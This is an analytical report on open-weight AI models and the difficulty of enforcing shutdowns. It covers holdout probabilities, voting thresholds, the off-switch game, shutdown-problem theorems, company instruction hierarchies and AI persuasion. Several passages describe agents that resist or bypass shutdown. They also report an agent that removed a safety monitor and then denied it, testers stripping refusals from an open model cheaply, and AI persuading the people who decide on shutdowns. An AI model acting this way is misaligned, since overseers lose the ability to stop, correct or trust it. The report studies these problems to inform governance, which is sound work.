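In a letter that Quartz (2026) quotes, the chairs accept that companies have practical reasons to choose open models, including lower costs, more scope for customisation and less reliance on a few providers. DoorDash's chief technology officer called a Moonshot model cheaper and better in quality, according to Fortune (2026).

In AISI's tests, a long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, compared with an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, so the comparison overstates its advantage, but many customers don't need the strongest model. Competition from cheap open models also presumably limits what developers of closed models can charge.

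Privacy is another advantage. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to the developer. Researchers benefit too, because some safety work, including part of AISI's research on how models work internally, requires access to the weights.

Open models also protect users from a shutdown they had no part in. Fable's customers lost it for more than two weeks, but anyone running an open model on their own hardware would have kept access. For a foreign hospital or ministry, this may matter more than a few months' difference in ability, since neither the developer nor another country's government can change or withdraw a downloaded copy.

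A copy that keeps running after a mistaken shutdown order also keeps running after a justified one. Safeguards built into the model offer little protection. Bot Mutiny reports that testers reduced the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders can use the same models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

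Some recent evidence favours the critic. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, another open Zhipu model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Even with the same model, a hospital could not have installed a fix that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had not yet shipped.

Open release is easiest to justify when a model's misuse would do limited harm, because nobody is likely to need to stop every copy. For a model that can carry out serious attacks by itself, the important decision comes before publication. Open models trail closed ones by several months, which gives officials time to see what an ability does in a hosted model and defenders time to prepare. But the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apply to certain closed models and, according to The Next Web, do not seem to cover open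 ones so far.

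## When one refusal is enough to keep a system running

If thousands of people hold copies of a model, an order to shut it down works completely only if every one of them obeys or somebody makes them. This suggests an argument that a general stop is bound to fail:

1. Many parties can run the system.
2. They have different reasons for running it, so no single threat or offer will move them all.
3. At least one of them will therefore refuse to stop.
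4. One running copy is enough to cause the harm.
5. So a general stop fails.

The first step of the argument fails for a hosted model like Fable, because Anthropic alone could withdraw it from all users. That step holds for open-weight models, although only people with suitable hardware can refuse to stop and keep a model running.

### Why someone would refuse

The most ordinary reason to refuse a shutdown is money. A company that sells a service built on the model loses revenue when the model stops, and also loses customers if its competitors keep operating.

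Other organisations have come to depend on the model without earning anything from it directly. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the network-testing company Ookla of problems that Americans reported with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Ookla counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of reports for the whole period. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. A service that was gaining users quickly would pass that mark more often towards the end of the period, so the rise probably overstates how much less reliable the services became. But it suggests that many more people now notice when one of them stops.

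The withdrawal of Fable showed how such people react. Three days later, roughly 100 security professionals published an open letter demanding that the government reverse its order. They complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and put America's lead in AI at risk (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Several ran or worked for security companies, so they also had a commercial interest. The letter is good evidence of their motive, but it doesn't show that they would have defied the order, since they had no copies of Fable to keep running.

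The concern in the letter about America's lead points to rivalry between states. Two governments might both prefer that neither run a dangerous system, yet both keep running one because each fears being the only one to stop. Bengio and colleagues note that strategic pressure and the expectation of a lasting advantage from early adoption already shape decisions about where to deploy AI.

A government may also refuse because it distrusts whoever controls the shutdown. The day after Fable was shut off, Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) called the loss of access a "wake-up call" for Europe, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) reported that the subject had come up at the G7 summit within the week. Four months later, Reiners (2026) argued in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that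 the brief shutoff was increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty, meaning AI that does not depend on a foreign power. If European governments act on that desire, more parties will be able to run advanced systems and have a reason to ignore an American request to stop. A shutdown that looks arbitrary may therefore make the next one harder to carry out.

Finally, some people want the harm, and others believe that AI should be free of human control, including some who have grown attached to a system or worry about its welfare. Bengio and colleagues say it is very uncertain how common such motives are, and whether people who have them could direct a future system to undermine control. If one refusal is enough to keep a system running, these motives can matter even if they are rare.

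### The chance of at least one holdout

Suppose *n* parties can run the system, and each refuses to stop with probability *p*, whatever the others do. They all comply with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one holdout is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance that each party refuses | 20 parties | 100 parties | 1,000 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
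| 5% | 64% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |

Nobody knows the right value of *p* for an AI shutdown, and it must differ greatly between a hospital and a criminal gang. But with 1,000 parties, each would have to refuse less than about once in 9,500 times to keep the chance of a holdout below 10%, and it is hard to think of a law that people obey so reliably.

Voluntary stops sometimes hold. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of American microbiologists who agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on guidelines for resuming the work. But the scientists gave up less than a year of research, and they shared a profession whose members could notice a breach. Holders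 of a downloaded model may be anonymous, and a shutdown would mean giving up the model permanently.

### When refusals influence one another

The formula assumes that each decision is independent, but people watch what others do. *Rational Groupthink* (2014), a mathematical study, models people who each receive private information and see one another's past choices. If one person keeps choosing the wrong action, a second person takes this as evidence that it is right and becomes more likely to choose it too, so their mistakes are linked.

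Linked decisions can make a complete stop more likely. Suppose that nobody refuses in nine emergencies out of ten, and that in the tenth, perhaps because the evidence is disputed, each party refuses with probability 10%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one holdout among 1,000 parties is 10%, compared with over 99.99% if they decide independently. However, a failed stop is worse, with about 100 holdouts instead of 10.

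This result depends on every party obeying in all nine of the easier emergencies. If each party had even a 0.1% chance of refusing in those, the overall chance of a holdout would be about 67%. So linked decisions weaken the argument, but they make a general stop workable only if hardly anyone refuses for reasons of their own.

People organising a stop can also use influence. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that a large or prominent first mover can change what everyone else expects, and that conditional promises can together amount to an unconditional joint one. For example, five cloud companies might each promise to stop serving a model if the other four do, so that none risks losing customers by stopping alone. Such promises would suit companies and governments that are mainly worried about a competitor, but they wouldn't bind a private person who never made one.

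### When one copy is not enough

The harm one copy of a model can do varies widely. Someone who wants help making a weapon may need only one copy. One copy might also be enough to start with if it can break into other computers and copy itself. But running thousands of agents at once, or sending personalised scam messages to a whole country, takes a lot of hardware.

For harms of that kind, the number of holdouts matters less than their share of the computing power. Suppose 1,000 parties can run a model. Ten large operators each have 9% of the total computing power, and the other 990 share the remaining 10%. One harm requires 5% of the total.

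Any one of the large operators could cause this harm, but it would take almost 500 of the small ones working together. If each party has a 1% chance of refusing, about ten small parties will refuse, and together they will have 0.1% of the computing power. The danger then comes almost entirely from the ten large operators. The chance that at least one of them refuses is 9.6%, while the chance that at least one party of any size refuses is over 99.99%.

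Ten data-centre operators are also much easier to find and inspect than 990 small users. But they may have the most to lose from stopping, and their refusals may be linked because they compete. Models also keep getting more efficient, so a small holdout who is harmless this year may be able to do harm later.

Some harms have no threshold and grow with use. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, for example, a stop that ends 99% of its use prevents most of the injuries. The conclusion that a general stop fails therefore applies only to harms that a single copy can cause, and only if many people have copies and the authorities can't find them all.

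### The unilateralist's curse

Holdouts may mean well. Bostrom and colleagues show that a group of well-meaning people will take a harmful step too often if any member can take it alone and each relies on their own judgement. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

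Bostrom and colleagues' model applies directly to a system that should stop. Let *V* be the true value to society of keeping the system running, which here is negative. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and keeps the system running if their estimate is positive. In the model, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If *V* is −1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the system should run. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ, which is the holdout formula again. It is about 50% for four people and 58% for five.

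Even when a system is more obviously harmful, someone is likely to keep it running by mistake if enough people can run it. At *V* = −3, each person makes this mistake only about once in 740 times, but a group of 1,000 still has a 74% chance of including someone who does. The average of their estimates would be close to the truth, but the most favourable estimate decides whether the system keeps running, and in a group of 1,000 that estimate is usually far too high.

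Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their information before deciding. People can also correct for the curse by asking what they should believe if everyone else has considered the same question and decided to stop. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally likely beforehand, a person deciding alone should go ahead if they estimate the initiative's value to be above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could each act, and to 1 when four could. A simpler remedy is to accept a majority vote even while disagreeing with it.

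*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility suffer much less from the unilateralist's curse, so it isn't an unavoidable flaw of collective action. That is encouraging for a university or hospital that wants to do the right thing. But a company that keeps a model running to protect its revenue hasn't misjudged anything, so asking it to be more humble won't help.

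Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general, which would include a lone refusal. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss a case that seems to favor acting alone, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War though most others with access presumably thought it wrong to do so. They answer that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that even if dissent has done more good than harm, this may be because people in the past deferred too much to authority.

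For AI, the strength of this objection depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A hospital that kept its own copy of a model running despite an unjustified shutdown order would probably have done some good. But if the order was justified and the copy helps cause a disaster, nobody can undo the hospital's mistake afterwards.

### How many votes a stop should need

The curse also applies in reverse. When any one party can block a plan, the party most pessimistic about it decides whether it goes ahead, and good plans fail too often. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

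Needless shutdowns become likely if any one party can stop a system, but if everyone must agree, a single refusal can block a necessary one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how changing the number of approvals an organisation requires reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose five people vote on whether to stop a system. Each votes to stop it in 90% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, and their errors are independent.

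| Votes needed to stop | Chance of missing a real emergency | Chance of stopping for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 8% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Sah and Stiglitz prove that a simple majority is best if voters are equally prone to both errors and approving every proposal would break even on average. Otherwise, the best rule depends on how often alarms are real and how much harm each error does. If one alarm in 20 is real, requiring three of five votes to stop the system minimizes expected harm when missing an emergency is between about 2 and 170 times as harmful as a needless stop. Requiring two votes is best between about 170 and 14,000 times, and requiring only one is best only above that.

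A rule that lets anyone stop the system therefore suits cases where the danger is extreme or an interruption does very little harm. Anyone can press an escalator's red button, for instance, and a needless stop usually just means a short walk. Making a shutdown brief and narrow also limits the harm of a needless stop. It would be reasonable to let one person pause one capability for an hour, but to require a majority to take a whole service away for a week. Requiring everyone to agree makes sense only when a needless stop would be far worse than a missed emergency, about 38 times as bad in this example. That might be the case if switching a system off could black out a city and the suspected fault was minor.

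The figures in the table are too optimistic if the voters tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of this problem when AI agents vote on a decision. Agents built on the same underlying model may share its errors, and they tend to move towards whatever the others seem to think. Five votes from copies of one model may be worth little more than one vote. Five officials who have read the same briefing from the developer have a similar problem.

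Requiring unanimity for a shutdown also gives the decision to whoever least wants to stop the system. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) shows that someone who needs everybody's agreement in effect has to convince only the most reluctant party. In a shutdown, that might be the company with the most revenue at stake, or an official whom the system itself has persuaded.

All of this assumes the voters want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, considers parties that want different things. His example is cooling the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which is cheap enough for one country to do alone. Without rules, the country that wants the most cooling, which he calls a "free driver", sets the level for everyone. Someone who keeps a dangerous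 AI system running would be in much the same position, because others can't opt out of the consequences.

Weitzman's solution is to require more votes to increase cooling than to decrease it. If too much cooling is three times as harmful as too little, an increase should need three-quarters of the votes and a decrease only one-quarter. If the same rule were applied to AI, a quarter of the voters could stop a system, and restarting it would take three-quarters. That would at least provide a rule for restarting, which most existing instruments lack.

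He proves that his rule minimises total losses, but only if everyone agrees on how much worse one error is than the other, and if losses rise in proportion to the distance from each party's preferred level. He acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. For AI, a quarter of the voters could also keep a useful service off indefinitely, perhaps to hurt a competitor. An independent review after a fixed period would reduce this danger.

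Once people have downloaded copies of a system, stopping it completely requires every holder to comply, so in practice a majority decision isn't enough. A vote can settle whether the system ought to stop, but the holders still need a reason to obey the result.

### What would make more people stop

For a company that cares mainly about money, the decision comes down to a comparison. Let *B* be what it gains by continuing, *S* the compensation it would get for stopping, *q* the chance that inspectors catch it if it refuses, and *L* the penalty. The company does better by stopping if

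*S* + *qL* > *B*

Suppose that running the model for another month is worth $30 million and there is no compensation for stopping. If inspectors catch one holdout in ten, the penalty has to exceed $300 million to deter a firm. Many firms don't have that much, and a firm can't lose more than it has, so raising the penalty further would not deter them. Better inspection can deter some of these firms, because if inspectors catch half of all holdouts, the penalty only has to exceed $60 million.

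Legal liability would make a holdout pay for the harm its copy does after a stop order. This should influence large companies, which have assets to lose and are easy to sue. It would have much less effect on an anonymous user, or on a small firm that would go bankrupt instead of paying. Compulsory insurance could partly solve this problem, since an insurer deciding whether to cover a small firm would have good reason to ask what models it runs and whether it has practised switching them off.

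Insurance might also replace the income a company loses during a shutdown, but a general stop would hit every policyholder on the same day, and insurers would find it hard to pay them all at once. Governments might then have to provide the compensation. They would have to fix the terms beforehand and pay only those who stop promptly, because if they improved the offer for the last few holdouts, companies would learn to wait next time.

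Compensation does little for a hospital that can't do its work without the model. The hospital needs another way of working. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep the skills to do the job themselves, and tested procedures for changing over. They also point out that the fallback has to be independent of the failure. A second copy of the same model protects a hospital from a broken server, but if the model itself is the problem, the copy has to be switched off too.

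Some businesses are starting to hear this advice. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, tells organisations to plan for a shutdown because one could disrupt their daily operations. An untested plan may not work. Regular drills, in which an organisation works without its AI for a few hours, would show where it depends on the AI and how long it could cope without it. Drills would also make it harder for the organisation to exaggerate the harm a shutdown would cause when asking for an exemption.

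A government that promises to stop if its rivals do needs evidence that they have stopped, so inspection is at least as important between states as it is for companies. Inspection is most practical in big data centres, which is also where it matters most for large-scale harms. Governments that distrust whoever controls the switch may also want the safeguards suggested for chip licences, such as shared keys and a quick appeal.

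*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "soft" commitment devices, which change incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. Fines, insurance and compensation are soft, and a chip that stops working when its licence expires would be hard. Soft measures could probably get most businesses and public services to comply, and hard ones could limit the computing power of some of the rest. But a person who wants to cause harm, or who believes that AI should be free, has no reason to accept any of these measures. If that person has a copy of the system that runs on an ordinary computer, the authorities have to find that computer to shut the copy down.

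## Whose instruction to stop an AI should obey

Fines, inspections and chip locks act on a model from outside, and they work better if the model cooperates. An agent that stops when told to and reports which accounts and machines it is using leaves the authorities much less to find. Research on what would give an AI a reason to cooperate has mostly considered one machine and one human. When an AI has millions of users, someone also has to decide whose instruction to stop it should obey.

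### The off-switch game

A machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so if fetching coffee is its only goal, it has a reason to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a robot would do better by leaving the switch alone. Their robot moves first and has three options:

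- It acts immediately, bypassing the human.
- It switches itself off.
- It tells the human what it plans to do and waits, and the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, the robot does best by waiting for the human to decide. The human will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

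Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. A good action goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the human errs more often than that, a robot that cares only about the human's welfare should ignore the switch.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident.

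| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot defers only if the human's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. That is reasonable when the robot's confidence is justified. But a badly designed robot may be 99% sure and wrong, and it would then bypass a fairly careful human when the off switch matters most.

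Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Deferring helps because the human's choice carries information about whether the action is good. If the off switch were pressed at random, the robot would gain nothing by deferring.

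They also consider people who err more often when less is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person chooses wrongly about 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when only 1 is. Some people shouldn't have an off switch. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer one to a toddler riding alone to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

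Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making the robot very unsure of everything, in order to keep it deferential, makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions to choose from. They point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it could from that source, and then decide for itself. The game also leaves out the possibility that the robot influences the human's judgement.

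Today's chatbots don't explicitly estimate anyone's welfare before each action, so the game can't predict what a particular model will do when told to stop. It is more useful for showing that a designer would have to get both the machine's confidence and its estimate of the human's confidence right.

### One user's mistake is another user's goal

An error rate makes sense only if there is a fact about which choice was right. Suppose an AI serves Anna, but Ben controls its off switch. Ben always knows what is good for him, but his interests are the opposite of Anna's on a fraction *d* of possible actions, and this is equally likely whether an action is good or bad for her. Ben therefore makes the wrong choice for Anna with probability *d*. With the same numbers as before, deferring to him is worth 6 − 10*d* to her. If they disagree about more than 40% of actions, an AI that serves only Anna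 should bypass Ben's switch.

Disagreement therefore has the same effect as incompetence. An AI built to serve a company could see a sensible regulator as someone who keeps pressing the stop button by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second human to future work.

The AI could instead try to maximise the total benefit to Anna and Ben. But then neither person's decision would show whether the total is positive. If an action is worth 10 to Anna and −6 to Ben, the total is positive, but Ben will stop it. If it is worth 6 to Anna and −10 to Ben, the total is negative, but Anna will let it run. The AI would have to learn how strongly each of them feels, and both would have a reason to exaggerate. Somebody would also have to make the political judgement that a point for Anna counts the same as a point for Ben, which the AI could not discover by watching them.

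Voting avoids the need to compare points, but it can fail to produce an answer when there are more than two options. Suppose three users rank them like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keep running | Restrict | Shut down |
| Ben | Restrict | Shut down | Keep running |
| Carla | Shut down | Keep running | Restrict |

Two of the three would rather keep the system running than restrict it. Two would rather restrict it than shut it down, and two would rather shut it down than keep it running, so whichever option the AI chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

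Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that this problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no method of combining people's complete rankings into a consistent group ranking can always respect unanimous preferences, compare each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't cover people who leave some options unranked, but *Graph Aggregation* (2016) discusses a variant for incomplete rankings that still have a best or worst option. A related result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, implies that voters can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

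These theorems are probably a smaller obstacle to shutdown than they seem. A majority vote can settle a choice between running and stopping. The cycle also depends on Carla, who prefers both extremes to the compromise, perhaps because she thinks restrictions create false confidence. If everyone had a favourite level of restriction and liked other levels less the further they were from it, the cycle couldn't occur. The harder problem is that an AI has no neutral way to decide who gets a vote. Humans have to decide that beforehand, along with how many votes are needed to stop the AI.

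### Why it is hard to build an AI that doesn't mind

An AI that was indifferent to being shut down would stop for whoever pressed the button, without having to judge who was right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for such an AI: people can safely turn it off, it neither blocks nor triggers the shutdown mechanism, and it otherwise pursues its objectives effectively.

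The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved theorems about how hard it is to meet all three. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his set-up, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several ways. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, and its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. "Preference" here describes what the agent would choose and implies nothing about feelings. He also assumes that the agent plans by working backwards from its last decision. Such an agent picks the option whose likely results it prefers, and that often means interfering with the button.

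Suppose an agent's goal gives it 10 points if it keeps running and 4 if it shuts down, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 points. If preventing the press loses the agent 1 point, prevention is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent prevents it. The designers might try to fix this by raising the value of shutdown to 12. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10.6, but if pressing it also loses the agent 1 point, pressing is worth 12 − 1 = 11, so the agent shuts itself down without being asked.

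Setting both values to 10 would remove the incentive only while they stay equal. If the agent finds a better way to do its job, running is again worth more than 10. The designers can't fix this by making the agent indifferent between shutdown and every way of running. An agent with consistent preferences that valued doing its job well and doing it badly the same as shutdown would also be indifferent between the two, so it would be useless even though it was safe to switch off.

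Patience makes the problem worse. Another of Thornley's theorems shows that the more an agent values the future, the more it will give up now to control the button. Suppose an agent earns 1 point each day it runs. If it values each day half as much as the day before, all its future days together are worth 1 point today, so it would give up at most 1 point to avoid a shutdown that was otherwise certain. If it values each day 99% as much as the day before, they are worth 99 points. Companies want agents that can carry out long projects, so they are likely to want patient ones.

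One way to avoid the theorems' conclusions is to drop some of their assumptions. An agent could lack a preference between running and shutting down without being exactly indifferent, as a person might have no preference between two very different careers even after one offers slightly more pay. Such an agent could still prefer doing its job well to doing it badly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* examines such incomplete preferences, but it is a theoretical paper, and training a large model to have them reliably is a different task.

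*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that many agents would favour preventing shutdown under Thornley's conditions, but questions whether this supports the claim that shutdown is catastrophically difficult. That doubt seems fair, because an agent that would prefer to keep running may be unable to prevent shutdown, or may gain too little to make interference worthwhile. The theorems are best read as a warning that training a model to pursue goals well won't by itself make it cooperate with shutdown.

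### The rankings that companies publish

The leading companies write down whose instructions come first and train their models to follow that order. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and released the current version on 29 October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the new version with the previous one, describes five levels of authority. OpenAI uses "developer" for a business that builds a product on its models, which is usually called a deployer.

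| Level | What it contains | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Nobody, whatever they write in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's rules for a particular product or age group | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer's instructions, and defaults it can change | OpenAI, or the deployer |
| User | The user's instructions, and defaults the user can change | Anyone higher up, or the user |
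| Guideline | Weak defaults, such as not swearing | Anyone, even without saying so explicitly |

A ranking handles conflicts between users by deciding in advance whose instructions take priority. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that users' goals may differ from the deployer's, and gives the deployer's messages more authority when both are present. OpenAI expects competition to discourage deployers from imposing overly restrictive rules on their customers. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions and found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

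OpenAI wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than work out for themselves what would benefit humanity. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that they should do so even when some people might disagree with the result. This directly answers the problem of Anna and Ben, but it does so by giving up on finding the choice that is best for everyone.

The October version added a root-level rule about human oversight. A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, evaluate, correct, replace or shut down the model, and must obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. It may not hide relevant information, obstruct a correction or get around monitoring, directly or indirectly. The same applies to people's control over future models. A model that disagrees with a decision should raise the concern through a proper channel where one exists.

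Under OpenAI's rule, according to 日本時事新聞, the model's own judgement can also be wrong even when it is confident, and doesn't take priority over legitimate decisions by the people responsible for governing it. The rule therefore applies even when the off-switch game gives no reason to defer. In that game, a robot that was 99% sure of itself would bypass a human who erred 2% of the time, but a model that followed OpenAI's rule would still stop.

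Whether an AI should obey an instruction to stop depends largely on who counts as "authorised" to give it. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent to stop arranging a delivery, but the shop has told it to complete every order. The ranking alone would put the shop's instruction first, but the rule about pausing supports stopping if the customer counts as having authority over that task. A sensible reading would let each person stop work the agent is doing on their behalf, without letting a customer shut down the shop's whole service.

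Governments don't have their own level of authority. Under the 2025 version, text that a model reads on a website, in a quoted document or in a tool's output has no authority unless someone higher up grants it. If that still holds, as Mowshowitz's comparison suggests, a regulator's shutdown order emailed to an agent would have no more authority than any other email. This is a good precaution, because otherwise anyone could stop a hospital's agent with a forged email. But it means a government has to go through the company, as it did with Fable.

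Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. The January 2026 version also sets an order of trust, with Anthropic generally first, then "operators", who are deployers, and then users. The order isn't strict, because users have some protections that an operator can't remove. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to resist shutdown or retraining.

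Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that training doesn't fully achieve what they describe. Anthropic writes that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals, and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the document. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The previous version already told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, so a more explicit rule may help, but only if training gets models to follow it. Perez finds engineering progress on the problem of systems that resist being stopped, but no robust solution.

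OpenAI's new rule also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a test. OpenAI reasons that safety tests are informative only if a model behaves the same way in training, testing and ordinary use. This matters particularly for shutdown, because a model that obeyed an instruction to stop only when it recognised a test would falsely reassure its developer.

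### When someone else holds the weights

A model learns during training to rank instructions by their source, and nothing outside its weights enforces that ranking. OpenAI's 2025 Spec explains that the application, not the model, labels each message as coming from OpenAI, a deployer or a user. OpenAI can control the highest label when it hosts the model. But someone running a downloaded model with a similar ranking controls the software that applies the labels, and can give their own messages the highest one.

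Labels alone wouldn't remove the fixed rules at root level, but further training might. Testers cheaply removed most of the refusals from Zhipu's newest open model. This is indirect evidence, because they measured refusals of harmful requests and not cooperation with shutdown. But developers train both habits into a model, and there is no obvious reason why a habit of stopping should be much harder to remove. A company that licenses a closed model and trains it further for its own use might remove that habit too.

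Someone who defies a government's order to shut down their copy of a model might not need to change the model. If it obeys the person in charge of it, it will keep working for as long as that person tells it to. The order may never reach the model, because that person has no reason to pass it on.

Anthropic's January constitution says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should withdraw its help and become passive. But even then it should not resist shutdown or retraining, so a thief could train it to help again. A model taught to resist retraining by thieves might mistake its developer for one, and the developer would then be unable to correct it. Developers retrain their models far more often than anyone is known to steal them. Accepting retraining therefore seems better, but it makes the developer depend on keeping the weights secret, and a developer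 that publishes them has given up that protection.

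## How persuasive AI systems are

Every way of stopping an AI system depends at some point on a person's decision. An official must sign the order, a keyholder must refuse a chip licence, or an operator must disconnect the servers. An AI that can change people's minds might influence those decisions. Researchers have measured how well AI systems change people's minds in experiments with more than 100,000 participants, mostly on political opinions.

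### Fair and unfair persuasion

Persuasion is influence on what someone believes or does that the person could, at least in theory, resist. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for both fair and unfair means. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs.

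Suppose a chatbot is trying to get a man to have a flu vaccine. If it gives him accurate figures on how much the vaccine lowers his risk, it is using rational persuasion. If it keeps returning to how guilty he would feel if his elderly mother caught flu from him, so that he stops weighing the question, it is manipulating him, even if everything it says is true. If it tells him the pharmacy has one dose left when there are plenty, it is deceiving him. The vaccine might be good for him in all three cases, so a good outcome doesn't show the means were fair.

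Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. Most experiments record only whether people changed their minds, so a large effect is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

### How experiments measure it

In a typical experiment, participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as a policy proposal. A computer then randomly assigns each person either to talk with a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to join a control group, which often chats with an AI about something unrelated. Afterward, everyone rates the statement again.

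effect = average final agreement of the persuaded group − average final agreement of the control group

If the persuaded group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 percentage points. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so other influences, such as that day's news, should affect both equally. The first rating lets researchers correct for remaining differences and see who started out opposed. Some researchers contact people again weeks or months later to see how much of the change lasted.

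An average shift of 10 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five might have moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

### From conspiracy theories to politics

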